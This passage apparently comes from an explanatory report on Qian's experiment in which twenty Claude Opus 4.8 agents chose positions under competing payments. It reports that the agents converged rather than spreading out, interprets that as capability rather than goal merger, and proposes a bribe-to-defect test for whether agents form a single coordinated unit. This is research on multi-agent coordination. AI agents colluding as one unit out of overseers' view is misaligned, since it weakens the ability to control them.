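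Qian's population experiment appears to come closer to a merger because it measured what the paper calls "goal dispersion". Twenty copies of Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions on a line. One payment rose towards a peak at position 12, and another was available only at position 0. Agents also received a small bonus for matching their neighbours' choices. Qian tested nine combinations of the two main payments, running each eight times.

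Goal dispersion, the variance of the chosen positions, would have been 21.25 if the agents had spread out evenly. Qian had set 5.31 as the minimum for a lasting spread, but all 72 runs fell below it, with a highest value of 4.85 and a median of zero. Whenever the payment at position 0 was greater than the peak payment at position 12, all 20 agents gathered at position 0. When the peak payment was much greater than the payment at position 0, they gathered at or near position 12.

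When the two payments were closer, chance could decide the outcome. With payments of 8.4 at the peak and 6 at position 0, seven of the eight groups ended up near the peak and one near position 0. When Qian reduced the peak payment to 2.4 in further runs, all eight groups gathered at position 0. Qian treats this last comparison as exploratory because the planned test couldn't settle it.

The agents had the same model and the same payments, so their choices can match without any agent changing its goals, just as twenty strangers with the same price list may all go to the cheapest shop. In an earlier test by Qian, agents using a much smaller model stayed scattered, apparently because they couldn't understand the payments. The concentration may therefore reflect Claude's ability to find a good position more than any tendency for goals to converge.

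Researchers could test whether several agents have merged into one by giving them conflicting rewards, letting them agree on a common plan, and then offering one agent a larger reward to break the agreement. If that agent left and the others couldn't stop it, the group would be an alliance rather than a single agent, however similar its members' earlier choices had been.
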